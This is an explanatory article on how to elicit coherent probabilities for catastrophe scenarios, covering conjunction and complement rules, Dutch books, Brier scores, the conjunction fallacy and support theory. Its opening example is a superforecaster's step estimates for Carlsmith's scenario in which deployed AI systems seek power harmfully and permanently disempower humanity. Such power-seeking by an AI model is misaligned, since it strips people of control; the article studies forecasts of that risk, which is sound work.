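# Eliciting coherent probabilities for catastrophe scenarios, their steps and their complements

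## What coherence requires of a catastrophe forecast

Governments, funders and researchers who worry about nuclear war, engineered pandemics or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) often want to know the probability that the catastrophe happens by some date. They cannot estimate it by counting past cases, because the worst of these events have never happened, so they ask people to judge it. Some of these people are specialists in the hazard, and others are superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-run questions. They may be asked for the probability of the whole catastrophe, of each step towards it, and of the world avoiding it. A set of such probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Even experienced forecasters sometimes give incoherent sets.

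One superforecaster did so in September 2022. The forecasting company Good Judgment had asked a group of superforecasters to review a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects) by 2070. Carlsmith had split the scenario into six steps, and the project collected a probability for each step, given all the earlier ones, and a probability for the whole scenario. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the project. The last column below multiplies this forecaster's answers together.

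| Step, by 2070 and given all earlier steps | Forecaster's answer | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced AI systems that plan strategically becomes possible and affordable | 90% | 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 72% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 95% | 68% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 40% | 27% |
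| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 15% | 4.1% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 10% | 0.41% |

The same forecaster gave the whole scenario a 15% chance, which cannot be right if the step estimates are right. The scenario includes the fifth step, and the forecaster's own figures imply only a 4.1% chance of getting that far. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe is 85% based on the estimate for the whole scenario, but 99.6% based on the steps. If Good Judgment had also asked for that chance and been told 95%, it would have had three incompatible estimates from one person about one event. The forecaster may have been including other routes to disaster when answering 15%. The 15% would then be an estimate for a different event, but nobody could tell that from the number alone.

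### The rules

An event, in probability theory, is anything that will turn out either to have happened or not to have happened, such as "a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity before 2100". The complement of an event A is the event that A does not happen, and the two probabilities must sum to one:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.5 to Donald Trump being elected president and 0.7 to someone else being elected.

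The probability that A and B both happen, P(A and B), cannot exceed P(A) or P(B). More generally, if one event implies another, the first cannot be likelier than the second. A candidate who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, as Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, so the first probability cannot exceed the second. Human extinction by 2100 cannot be likelier than the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a catastrophe by 2050 cannot be likelier than the same catastrophe by 2100.

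The disjunction "A or B" is the event that at least one of A and B happens. Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the overlap twice, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. For example, before 2050 nuclear weapons will kill nobody, some people but fewer than a million, or a million or more. The probabilities in a partition must sum to 1. In another of Paleka and colleagues' examples, a forecaster breaks this rule by giving each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, which adds up to 120% even without counting other candidates.

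A conditional probability, P(B | A), is the probability of B given that A happens. Textbooks define it as P(A and B) divided by P(A), but a forecaster can judge it without doing the division. According to *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* (Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues, 2015), people suppose that A is true, adjust their other beliefs as little as consistency allows, and then judge B. They can do this even when they have no settled view of how likely A is. This matters for catastrophe forecasts because an expert on disease transmission may have a good idea of what follows a laboratory leak but little idea of how often leaks happen.

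Rearranging the definition gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), and repeating the move gives the chain rule for n steps:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

The factors on the right are step probabilities. Risk analysts use the rule to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event from the probabilities of steps that have precedents. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, cite Martin Hellman, who estimated the chance of nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events.

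Conditional probabilities also constrain the overall probability of a catastrophe C through the law of total probability: P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A). Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of nuclear war at 10% if the major powers sign an arms treaty and 20% if they do not. The overall risk is the average of the two, weighted by the chance of a treaty, so it cannot be 25% whatever that chance is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that seven leading language models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they followed this law.

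Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, state the general definition behind all these rules. Numbers assigned to a list of events are coherent if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its assigned number.

Applying the definition requires knowing how the events are logically related, since a reader who mistakes two different events for the same one can see incoherence where there is none. In their final round, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a median 80% chance that the systems in Carlsmith's first step would be feasible by 2070, and a median 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. Carlsmith observes that these forecasts are technically compatible because the two thresholds are defined differently, though he wonders whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

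### When the dependence is unknown

The chain rule needs conditional probabilities. Often an analyst has only the plain probability of each event taken by itself, with no information about how the events hang together. The rules then fix a range for the conjunction, which mathematicians call the Fréchet bounds. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max(p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), 0) ≤ P(all n happen) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

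The upper bound again comes from the conjunction rule, since a conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable event. The lower bound comes from adding up the probabilities that the events fail to happen. If three events have probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their failure probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9. The probability of at least one failure is therefore at most 0.9, which it reaches if no two failures ever coincide, so all three events happen together with a probability of at least 0.1. That probability rises to 0.6 if the first two events happen every time the third does. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) explains that every value in between is also possible, so the interval from 0.1 to 0.6 cannot be narrowed without further information. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves that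 the same bounds hold when the events are themselves conditional.

If 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are step probabilities, each given the steps before it, their product, 0.336, is the probability that all three events happen, even if the events are dependent. Many people would also multiply the numbers if they were unconditional probabilities, but this assumes independence, meaning that news about one event would not change the probability of the others. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so an analyst who does not record which kind of probability the expert gave cannot know whether the product is valid.

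A forecaster's probability for two events both happening can be incoherent because it is too high or too low. In an example from Cruz and colleagues, each event has a probability of 0.6, so the probability of both must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. An answer of 0.7 is too high, which is the better-known mistake. An answer of 0.1 looks cautious but is too low.

When probabilities are small, the range of possible joint probabilities is very wide in relative terms. Two safeguards that each fail with probability 1% fail together with a probability anywhere from zero to 1%. If the failures are independent, that probability is 0.01%, a hundredth of the upper bound. If both safeguards depend on the same power supply or the same inattentive operator, it may be much closer to 1%.

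### The Dutch book argument

The standard argument for obeying these rules, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats a probability as a betting price. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.51 should regard 51 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and should be willing to buy or sell at that price. Suppose this person gives 0.51 to an event and 0.51 to its complement, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. De Finetti's theorem, in the form that Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, states that forecasts for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only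 if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence.

The same trick works on a forecaster whose probability for the whole catastrophe doesn't match the product of the probabilities for its steps. For example, a forecaster might put the whole at 20% and its three steps at 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 10%. A bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket for $20 that pays $100 if the whole catastrophe happens. The bookmaker then bets $10 of that with the forecaster on the first step, at the forecaster's own odds. If the step happens, the bookmaker bets the resulting $20 on the second step, and if that happens too, bets the resulting $50 on the third. If every step happens, the bookmaker collects $100 and uses it to pay off the ticket. If any step fails, the bookmaker loses the $10 bet but owes nothing on the ticket.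 The bookmaker keeps the other $10 either way, because the forecaster paid $20 for a ticket whose payout the bookmaker could match by betting $10 with the forecaster.

The argument is weak as a warning about losing money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer entry on *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the obvious replies that the forecaster can decline to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and could profit if someone placed the same bets in the opposite direction. Catastrophe forecasters mostly do not bet, and winnings from a bet on human extinction would be hard to collect. The argument is more persuasive as a demonstration of inconsistency, which is how Ramsey and de Finetti understood incoherence. The forecaster has put two prices on the same thing, which is a fault in the forecast whether or not anybody trades on it.

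### The Brier score

Accuracy needs a different yardstick, one that compares forecasts with what happened. The usual choice comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form, for n questions with forecasts pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the score is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

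A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier's own version summed the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure on yes-or-no questions. The score is attractive because forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30% and reports 30% can expect a score of 0.21. Reporting 0% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". The score also favors coherence, because for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. Hess and Levine recount this theorem, which is due to Predd and colleagues.

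### Coherent and wrong

Coherence alone guarantees very little. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by precisely 150%. The forecaster gives probability 1 to every event that includes that outcome and 0 to every event that excludes it, and no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against them. Someone certain that civilisation will end in 2031, or certain that it will not, can likewise answer any number of questions about steps and complements without contradiction.

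Analysts can agree on the structure of a problem and still reach very different estimates. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other by Fouchier. Both estimates came from the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, so at least one is off by a factor of three thousand or more. Checking the multiplication in each estimate would not show which one is wrong.

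Removing contradictions can make forecasts worse. Yuan and colleagues had an off-the-shelf language model reconcile another model's inconsistent forecasts on real questions. This eliminated every violation the researchers measured among partitions and nested events, but made the Brier score 4% worse.

Still, if two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a forecaster who often contradicts themselves is probably making other mistakes too. When Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen language models about next-day stock returns, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found a similar pattern on news and prediction-market questions, but its strength depended on the consistency rule. Consistency about conditional probabilities was closely related to accuracy, while some other checks were only weakly related to it.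 Both results come from machines answering questions that resolved within days or months. It seems reasonable to expect something similar from human experts on nuclear war, but nobody can check it in the same way.

Coherence matters here mainly because it can be checked as soon as the forecaster answers, while catastrophe forecasts are hard to score against outcomes. A weather forecaster with a poor grasp of probability soon has a poor Brier score and can learn from it. Forecasts of existential catastrophe, in a phrase of Carl Sagan's that Beard and colleagues quote, are not open to experimental verification, "at least not more than once". If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, the superforecaster's 15% will get a Brier score of 0.0225 and the 0.41% implied by the steps will get about 0.00002. Lower scores are better,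 but this difference is hardly evidence for the lower forecast, which would have scored better 85 times in 100 even if the true chance had been 15%.

A coherence check can only find contradictions among the probabilities a forecaster gives. A forecaster who gives only one number between 0 and 1 is always coherent, and Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events to the list can only raise their measure of incoherence or leave it unchanged. Good Judgment could detect a contradiction in the superforecaster's answers only because it had asked about the six steps as well as the whole scenario. The arithmetic does not show whether the 15% should come down or the step probabilities should go up.

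## How people misjudge conjunctions and complements

Psychologists documented contradictions like the superforecaster's long before anyone asked about power-seeking AI. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems and found that they often judged a conjunction to be more likely than one of its parts. Many of the problems were about invented characters or games of chance. The one closest to catastrophe forecasting was about the Cold War, and most of the people who answered it were professionals.

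### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982, 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul answered questions about the following year. Most were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations, also in 1983. The second event cannot happen without the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which suit tiny probabilities because a single answer of 25% does not swamp dozens of answers near 0.1%.)

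Students made the same mistake about a natural disaster. In April 1982, 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, again in separate groups, estimated the probability of events in 1983. Their average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

The answer scale was coarse, with nine points from less than 0.01% to 50% or more, and the forecasters' two averages are close to the neighbouring points 0.1% and 0.5%. But those points differ by a factor of five, and making the averages compatible requires a correction of at least 3.4 times. The correction is larger if the invasion was only one of several ways to reach a break. If the forecasters thought that half the chance of a break came from an invasion of Poland, they should have given the break 0.94%, nearly seven times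 what they gave it.

Forecasters may have overestimated the probability of the detailed scenario, but those who saw only "suspension of diplomatic relations" may also have underestimated its probability, because they had to think of a reason for it themselves. Tversky and Kahneman describe the earthquake as a reminder that such a flood has a plausible cause, and a reminder of that kind can improve a forecast.

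They explain the excess by suggesting that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. A forecaster imagines the invasion, sees that a break would then be quite likely, and does not lower that figure enough to allow for the invasion itself being unlikely. Answers to questions about a health survey support this. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in the survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, and their estimates for that group averaged 45%. Other students estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. The students who erred may have been drawn towards this conditional figure, but their lower average shows that they were not simply answering the conditional question by mistake.

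### Contradictions between groups and within one person

Each Istanbul forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The versions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held roughly the same beliefs, but their averages contradict each other. Tversky and Kahneman call this a conjunction error. They reserve "conjunction fallacy" for a person who considers both events and still judges the conjunction more likely.

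Someone who sees both "a break" and "an invasion and a break" might take the first to mean a break without an invasion, and could then rate the second as more likely without contradiction. Comparing separate groups rules out this explanation, because the forecasters who saw only the break had no invasion to exclude. Separate questions are also closer to ordinary practice, where an analyst gets one target event and no second event to check it against.

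The weakness of comparing separate groups is that people may interpret a scale differently when they are judging different things. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum had separate groups rate the size of 9 and 221, and 9 got the higher rating, presumably because one group was thinking of small numbers and the other of large ones. This objection has some force against the Istanbul result, but less than against vague rating scales, because 0.5% has a fixed meaning.

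The evidence about individuals comes mostly from questions about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and was concerned as a student with discrimination and social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This violates the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to get people to follow the rule. When they reworded the single event as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still got it wrong. When they asked which event people would rather bet on, 56% chose the conjunction. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the conjunction as more probable on a rating scale.

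Medical expertise did not help much. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a given condition was to have them. In 91% of direct comparisons, the internists ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 who were asked whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, 60 said no. That assumption would have justified their ranking.

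Researchers designed all these problems to produce mistakes, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people make such mistakes elsewhere. Cruz and colleagues found that people's judgements about "and", "or" and "if" were usually coherent more often than expected by chance. The exception was the kind of problem known to cause the conjunction fallacy, where people remained incoherent even when the experimenters presented the two statements as premise and conclusion.

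Financial incentives reduce the conjunction fallacy only slightly. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) combined studies with 3,276 participants and found a reduction of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Do people misunderstand the question?

The main objection to these findings is that people sensibly answer a different question from the one the experimenter meant. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) lists many everyday meanings of "probable", including plausible, credible and supported by evidence. Listeners normally assume that what they hear is relevant. Linda's biography would be irrelevant to a question about the mathematics of sets, so people look for a meaning of "probable" that makes use of it. If they take the question to be which description is more plausible, they can choose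 the feminist bank teller without breaking any rule of probability.

Eighteen Munich students ranked the statements about Linda and then explained "probability" to an imagined foreigner. Fifteen of them broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of their 39 paraphrases of "probability" were mathematical. But they explained the word after ranking the statements, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

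A second experiment is more persuasive. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had people first rate how typical Linda was of each category. They reasoned that the biography would then have served its purpose, so people would have to take "probable" to mean something other than "typical". The share who broke the conjunction rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among people thinking aloud. The groups had fewer than 25 people each, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the effect so much larger.

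The objection is harder to apply to the professional forecasters in Istanbul, because professionals choosing between 0.1% and 0.5% are unlikely to be rating plausibility in the everyday sense. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a betting game without mentioning probability. Players chose a sequence of coloured faces and won $25 if it turned up in successive rolls of a die. With real money at stake, 65% picked a sequence that was one of the other options with an extra roll added, so it could win only if the shorter one did too.

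Asking for frequencies makes more difference. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one, the error rate was 25%, compared with 65% for percentages. It fell to 11% when people also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. That extra question also cut errors from 65% to 31% when people gave percentages, so it may help in forecasting surveys. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested frequencies, none of 20 students broke the rule. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute this to the word "frequency", which they say nearly everyone understands mathematically, while Tversky and Kahneman think that a group of 100 men helps people see that one set lies inside another. Part of the improvement comes from the type of answer requested, since frequency questions usually ask for estimates and probability questions for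 rankings. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reckon that asking for estimates alone removes about 30 percentage points of error.

### The joint experiments and their replication

These frequency results came from people who saw both events. Kahneman and Tversky later found that the conjunction error persisted with frequency wording when separate groups judged the events. Hertwig replied that "and" is ambiguous. For example, "friends and colleagues came to the party" includes friends who are not colleagues. Anyone who reads "bank tellers and feminists" that way should give a higher number for it than for bank tellers alone.

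Kahneman and Hertwig then designed experiments together, with a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compared "bank tellers and feminists" with the less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig predicted that the second wording would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. The experiments also used a second character, James, a rebellious dropout from a Bohemian family, with the categories "Republicans" and "artists". Each person saw one version and said how many out of 100 people like Linda or James would fit it. In some experiments, people also judged other occupations and pastimes. The table gives the average answers from these experiments and a later replication.

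| Experiment | Linda: bank tellers | Linda: "and" | Linda: "and are" | James: Republicans | James: "and" | James: "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (one other category) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| Second (no other categories) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| Third (five other categories, ranked first) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues (no other categories) | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

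Kahneman was right about Linda in the first experiment and about both characters in the third. The second experiment came out as Hertwig had predicted, which Kahneman admitted surprised him completely. Kahneman suggested that people pay closer attention to an item's wording when they judge it in isolation. Hertwig thought the other categories had distorted the comparison, mainly by pushing down the estimates for bank tellers.

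Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the comparison with 1,032 people online and, as in the second experiment, no other categories. People made the error about Linda under both wordings, and the averages were almost the same. If that result is right, the second experiment's result, which Kahneman had tried to explain, may have been a fluke. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) had already addressed the ambiguity more directly by checking how people understood "and". Most took it in the logical sense, and the fallacy persisted among those who did.

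The replication found no conjunction error for James, which is harder for Kahneman's side to explain. Mellers and colleagues had noticed in their first experiment that the error is less likely to appear when the likely and unlikely categories get similar estimates. The replication fits this pattern, with a gap of 49 people between feminists and bank tellers but only 18 between artists and Republicans. So ambiguity in "and" does not explain away the error, but the error depends heavily on the story. Catastrophe scenarios that combine a vivid, convincing step with a dull, improbable one are probably most at risk of it.

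Frequency wording is also harder to apply to catastrophes, because people can easily picture a hundred men in British Columbia but not a hundred versions of the twenty-first century. In surveys of extinction risk, the wording has its own effects on the answers.

### Support theory

Conjunctions are only one place where a description can change a probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). Its central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence for it that comes to the judge's mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B, when exactly one of them is, equals

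P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Swapping A and B gives P(B, A) = s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), so P(A, B) and P(B, A) always sum to 1. Support theory therefore predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its complement will be coherent, whatever their evidence.

Longer lists behave differently because of a second assumption. If a general description A covers the same ground as the separate possibilities A₁ and A₂, then

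s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Unpacking "nuclear war" into "deliberate nuclear war" and "accidental nuclear war" brings to mind possibilities that the general phrase did not, so the total support can rise but never fall. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur, and each has a support of 1 when somebody asks about it. The other two have a total support of 2 when considered separately, but only 1.5 when lumped together as "anything else". Each outcome then has a judged probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, so the three sum to 120%. "Anything else" has a judged probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%, so each outcome and its complement still sum to 100%.

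Tversky and Koehler's best-known data are about causes of death in the United States. One group of people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. Another group gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

In *Are Risk Assessments of a Terrorist Attack Coherent?* (2005), David Mandel found the same effect for terrorist attacks, which people were worried about at the time. Describing an attack by its subtypes raised the assessed risk, even though the shorter description already covered those subtypes. An agency that asks about "an attack" may therefore get a lower figure than one that lists the subtypes.

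In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking a description can also make it seem less likely if the examples are weak. For instance, death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" sounds less likely than death from disease. This contradicts the second assumption of support theory, that extra detail never reduces support. It also suggests that listing far-fetched routes to extinction in a catastrophe survey might lower the total estimate.

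The prediction about complements also has exceptions. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) asked questions so obscure that people had hardly any evidence either way, such as whether gasoline freezes at a higher temperature than alcohol. People gave low probabilities to both the claim and its reverse, so the two summed to less than 1. According to the formula, weak evidence on both sides should cancel out, leaving each probability near 50%. Some people seem to treat a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it.

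Much larger violations appear in a survey by Huang and colleagues, who questioned 1,451 Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) reanalysed the answers of 553 of them in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. Each person had estimated, in the same block of questions, the chance that Donald Trump would win a given state and the chance that Joe Biden would. On average, the sum of the two answers differed from 100% by 25 percentage points. This average ignores whether a sum was above or below 100%, so the errors may partly cancel out across people. But under the formula each person's answers sum to 100%, and many people's sums were not close to that.

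### Missing branches and arbitrary lists

The list itself can also mislead. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, usually including one for everything else. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a tree for a car that fails to start and asked what share of failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, plus "all other problems", to which people assigned 7.8% of failures.

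Other people saw the tree without its branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those problems now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to 46.8% based on the first group's figures but rose only to 14.0%. When the other three named branches were missing instead, "all other problems" should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%. Professional mechanics also gave the missing branches too little weight. A branch seemed more important when people saw it as two separate branches.

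A panel listing the routes to a catastrophe as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and "other causes" may assign far too little probability to the third category, and nothing in the list shows a forecaster that something is missing.

One explanation is that people do not think of causes they cannot see. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), argue that this cannot be the whole explanation. They propose that people first divide probability equally among the listed options and then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how somebody happened to divide up the possibilities, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. It appeared in all five of their studies, for separate events and for ranges of a quantity. People who knew more about the subject were less affected, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed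 the bias.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter for a rare event. Suppose a forecaster thinks, on reflection, that a war killing over a million people has a 2% chance, but starts from an equal split among the survey's options and moves only four-fifths of the way to that view. If the options are "over a million deaths" and "fewer", the forecaster starts at 50% and answers 11.6%. If the survey splits the larger death tolls into three ranges and keeps the smaller tolls as one option, the three ranges start at a total of 75% and end at 16.6%. If it splits the smaller tolls into three instead, the large war starts at 25% and ends at 6.6%. All three sets of answers sum to 100%, so each would pass a coherence check on its own.

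### Bad reasoning or noisy reasoning?

Tversky and Kahneman's general explanation is that people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a description or a causal story, which they call representativeness. Linda resembles a feminist, so adding feminism improves the fit. In their data, rankings of probability and of resemblance were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98 for Linda. When they replaced the biography with just "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

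A rival family of theories holds that the reasoning is sound and only the execution is noisy. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2014), suppose that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and that they misread each case with a small probability d. An event with true probability P then gets an average estimate of

(1 − 2d)P + d.

The first consequence is that people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. For an event and its complement, these errors cancel on average, so the mean sum is 1, though one person's estimates may sum to more or less. For a partition into n outcomes, the average total is 1 + (n − 2)d, which grows with the number of outcomes. The cause-of-death estimates fit this formula about as well as they fit support theory. Splitting one category into three should add 2d to the total, so the 15-point rise from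 58% to 73% implies that d is 7.5%.

The Bayesian sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater introduced in a 2020 paper of that name, gives nearly the same formula from different assumptions. In this model, people imagine N cases, of which S contain the event, and move their estimate towards 50% because a few cases are weak evidence. They answer (S + β) / (N + 2β), where a larger β moves the answer closer to 50%. With β at 1, somebody who imagines ten futures and finds no catastrophe answers 1/12, or about 8%. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater treat this shift as a reasonable response to scarce evidence, whereas Costello and Watts treat it as a side effect of misreading.

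Both accounts imply that unpacking a rare event into separate scenarios will inflate its estimated probability. Suppose that a catastrophe has a true probability of 0.1% and that d is 1%. People asked a single question about it will answer about 1.1% on average. If they are asked about ten separate ways it could happen, their answers will add up to about 10.1%, nearly all of it noise. According to support theory, the increase should depend on what each item brings to mind. With pure noise it depends only on the number of items, so dull scenarios should inflate the total as much as vivid ones.

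The theories also differ in their predictions about averages. If people misread all events at the same rate, the average estimate for a conjunction can never exceed the average for one of its parts, however much individuals vary. The Istanbul result is a difference between averages, so this simple version cannot explain it. Both noise theories need the extra assumption that people misread conjunctions more often or imagine fewer cases of them, which pulls those estimates harder towards 50%. At probabilities below 1%, a slightly stronger pull would be enough to explain the result. But when the events are likelier than not, the same pull should lower the estimates for conjunctions. Representativeness implies no such reversal, since a good story should seem plausible at any level of probability.

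One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments does not settle whether people misjudge conjunctions because they see a link between the events or because their judgments are noisy. They asked which was more probable, that a randomly chosen man, Mr F., had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% chose the conjunction. Only 29% did when the conjunction was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr G., was over 55. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the drop to the missing link between age and heart attacks. But removing the link also lowers the true probability of the conjunction. Most men who have had heart attacks are older, so the first conjunction is nearly as probable as the heart attack alone, and a little noise could reverse their order. The second conjunction is much less probable than the heart attack alone, so noise should reverse the order less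 often.

Which theory is right affects what can be done about incoherent forecasts. If the errors are random, asking people again and averaging their answers should reveal a consistent set of beliefs. The statistician Dennis Lindley held that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". Tversky and Kahneman quote this remark and disagree, arguing that people have several impressions of the same event and no master set of probabilities behind them. Both views are probably partly right. Noise explains a good deal of the excess in long lists, but it explains less naturally how people respond to a biography or an invasion.

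### Humans and GPT-5

In the election data, people had judged single states, conjunctions such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, and disjunctions such as Trump winning Nevada or Biden winning Georgia. Imannezhad and colleagues found that 58.5% of the conjunction judgements exceeded the estimate for at least one of the two parts, and about 22% exceeded both. Similarly, 57.5% of the disjunction judgements were lower than the estimate for at least one part. People did only a little better than if they had picked all three numbers at random, in which case the conjunction would have exceeded at least one part two-thirds of the time and both parts a third of the time.

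Their answers about pairs of states were even worse. Two states have four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities should sum to 100%, but the totals were off by 125 percentage points on average. A total cannot fall more than 100 points short, so an average miss that large must come mainly from totals far above 100%. This is hard to reconcile with the noise theories, because even if noise pulled all four answers the whole way to 50%, they would sum to 200%, only 100 points too high.

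Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the same 78 questions. They ran it 553 times, each time giving it the age, sex, education and home state of one of the human participants, and told it to answer as if the election had not happened yet. Its estimates for Trump and Biden in a state summed to almost exactly 100%, and so did its estimates for the four combinations. Its estimate for a conjunction still exceeded its estimate for one of the parts in 18.8% of cases, though it almost never exceeded both, and its error rate for disjunctions was 18.7%.

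The set-up made the complements easier. GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it estimated the second candidate's chances in a state, it could see its figure for the first and only had to subtract that from 100. People answered the same six questions in one block, so they had a similar opportunity but mostly did not use it. GPT-5 may also have used its knowledge of who won, regardless of its instructions.

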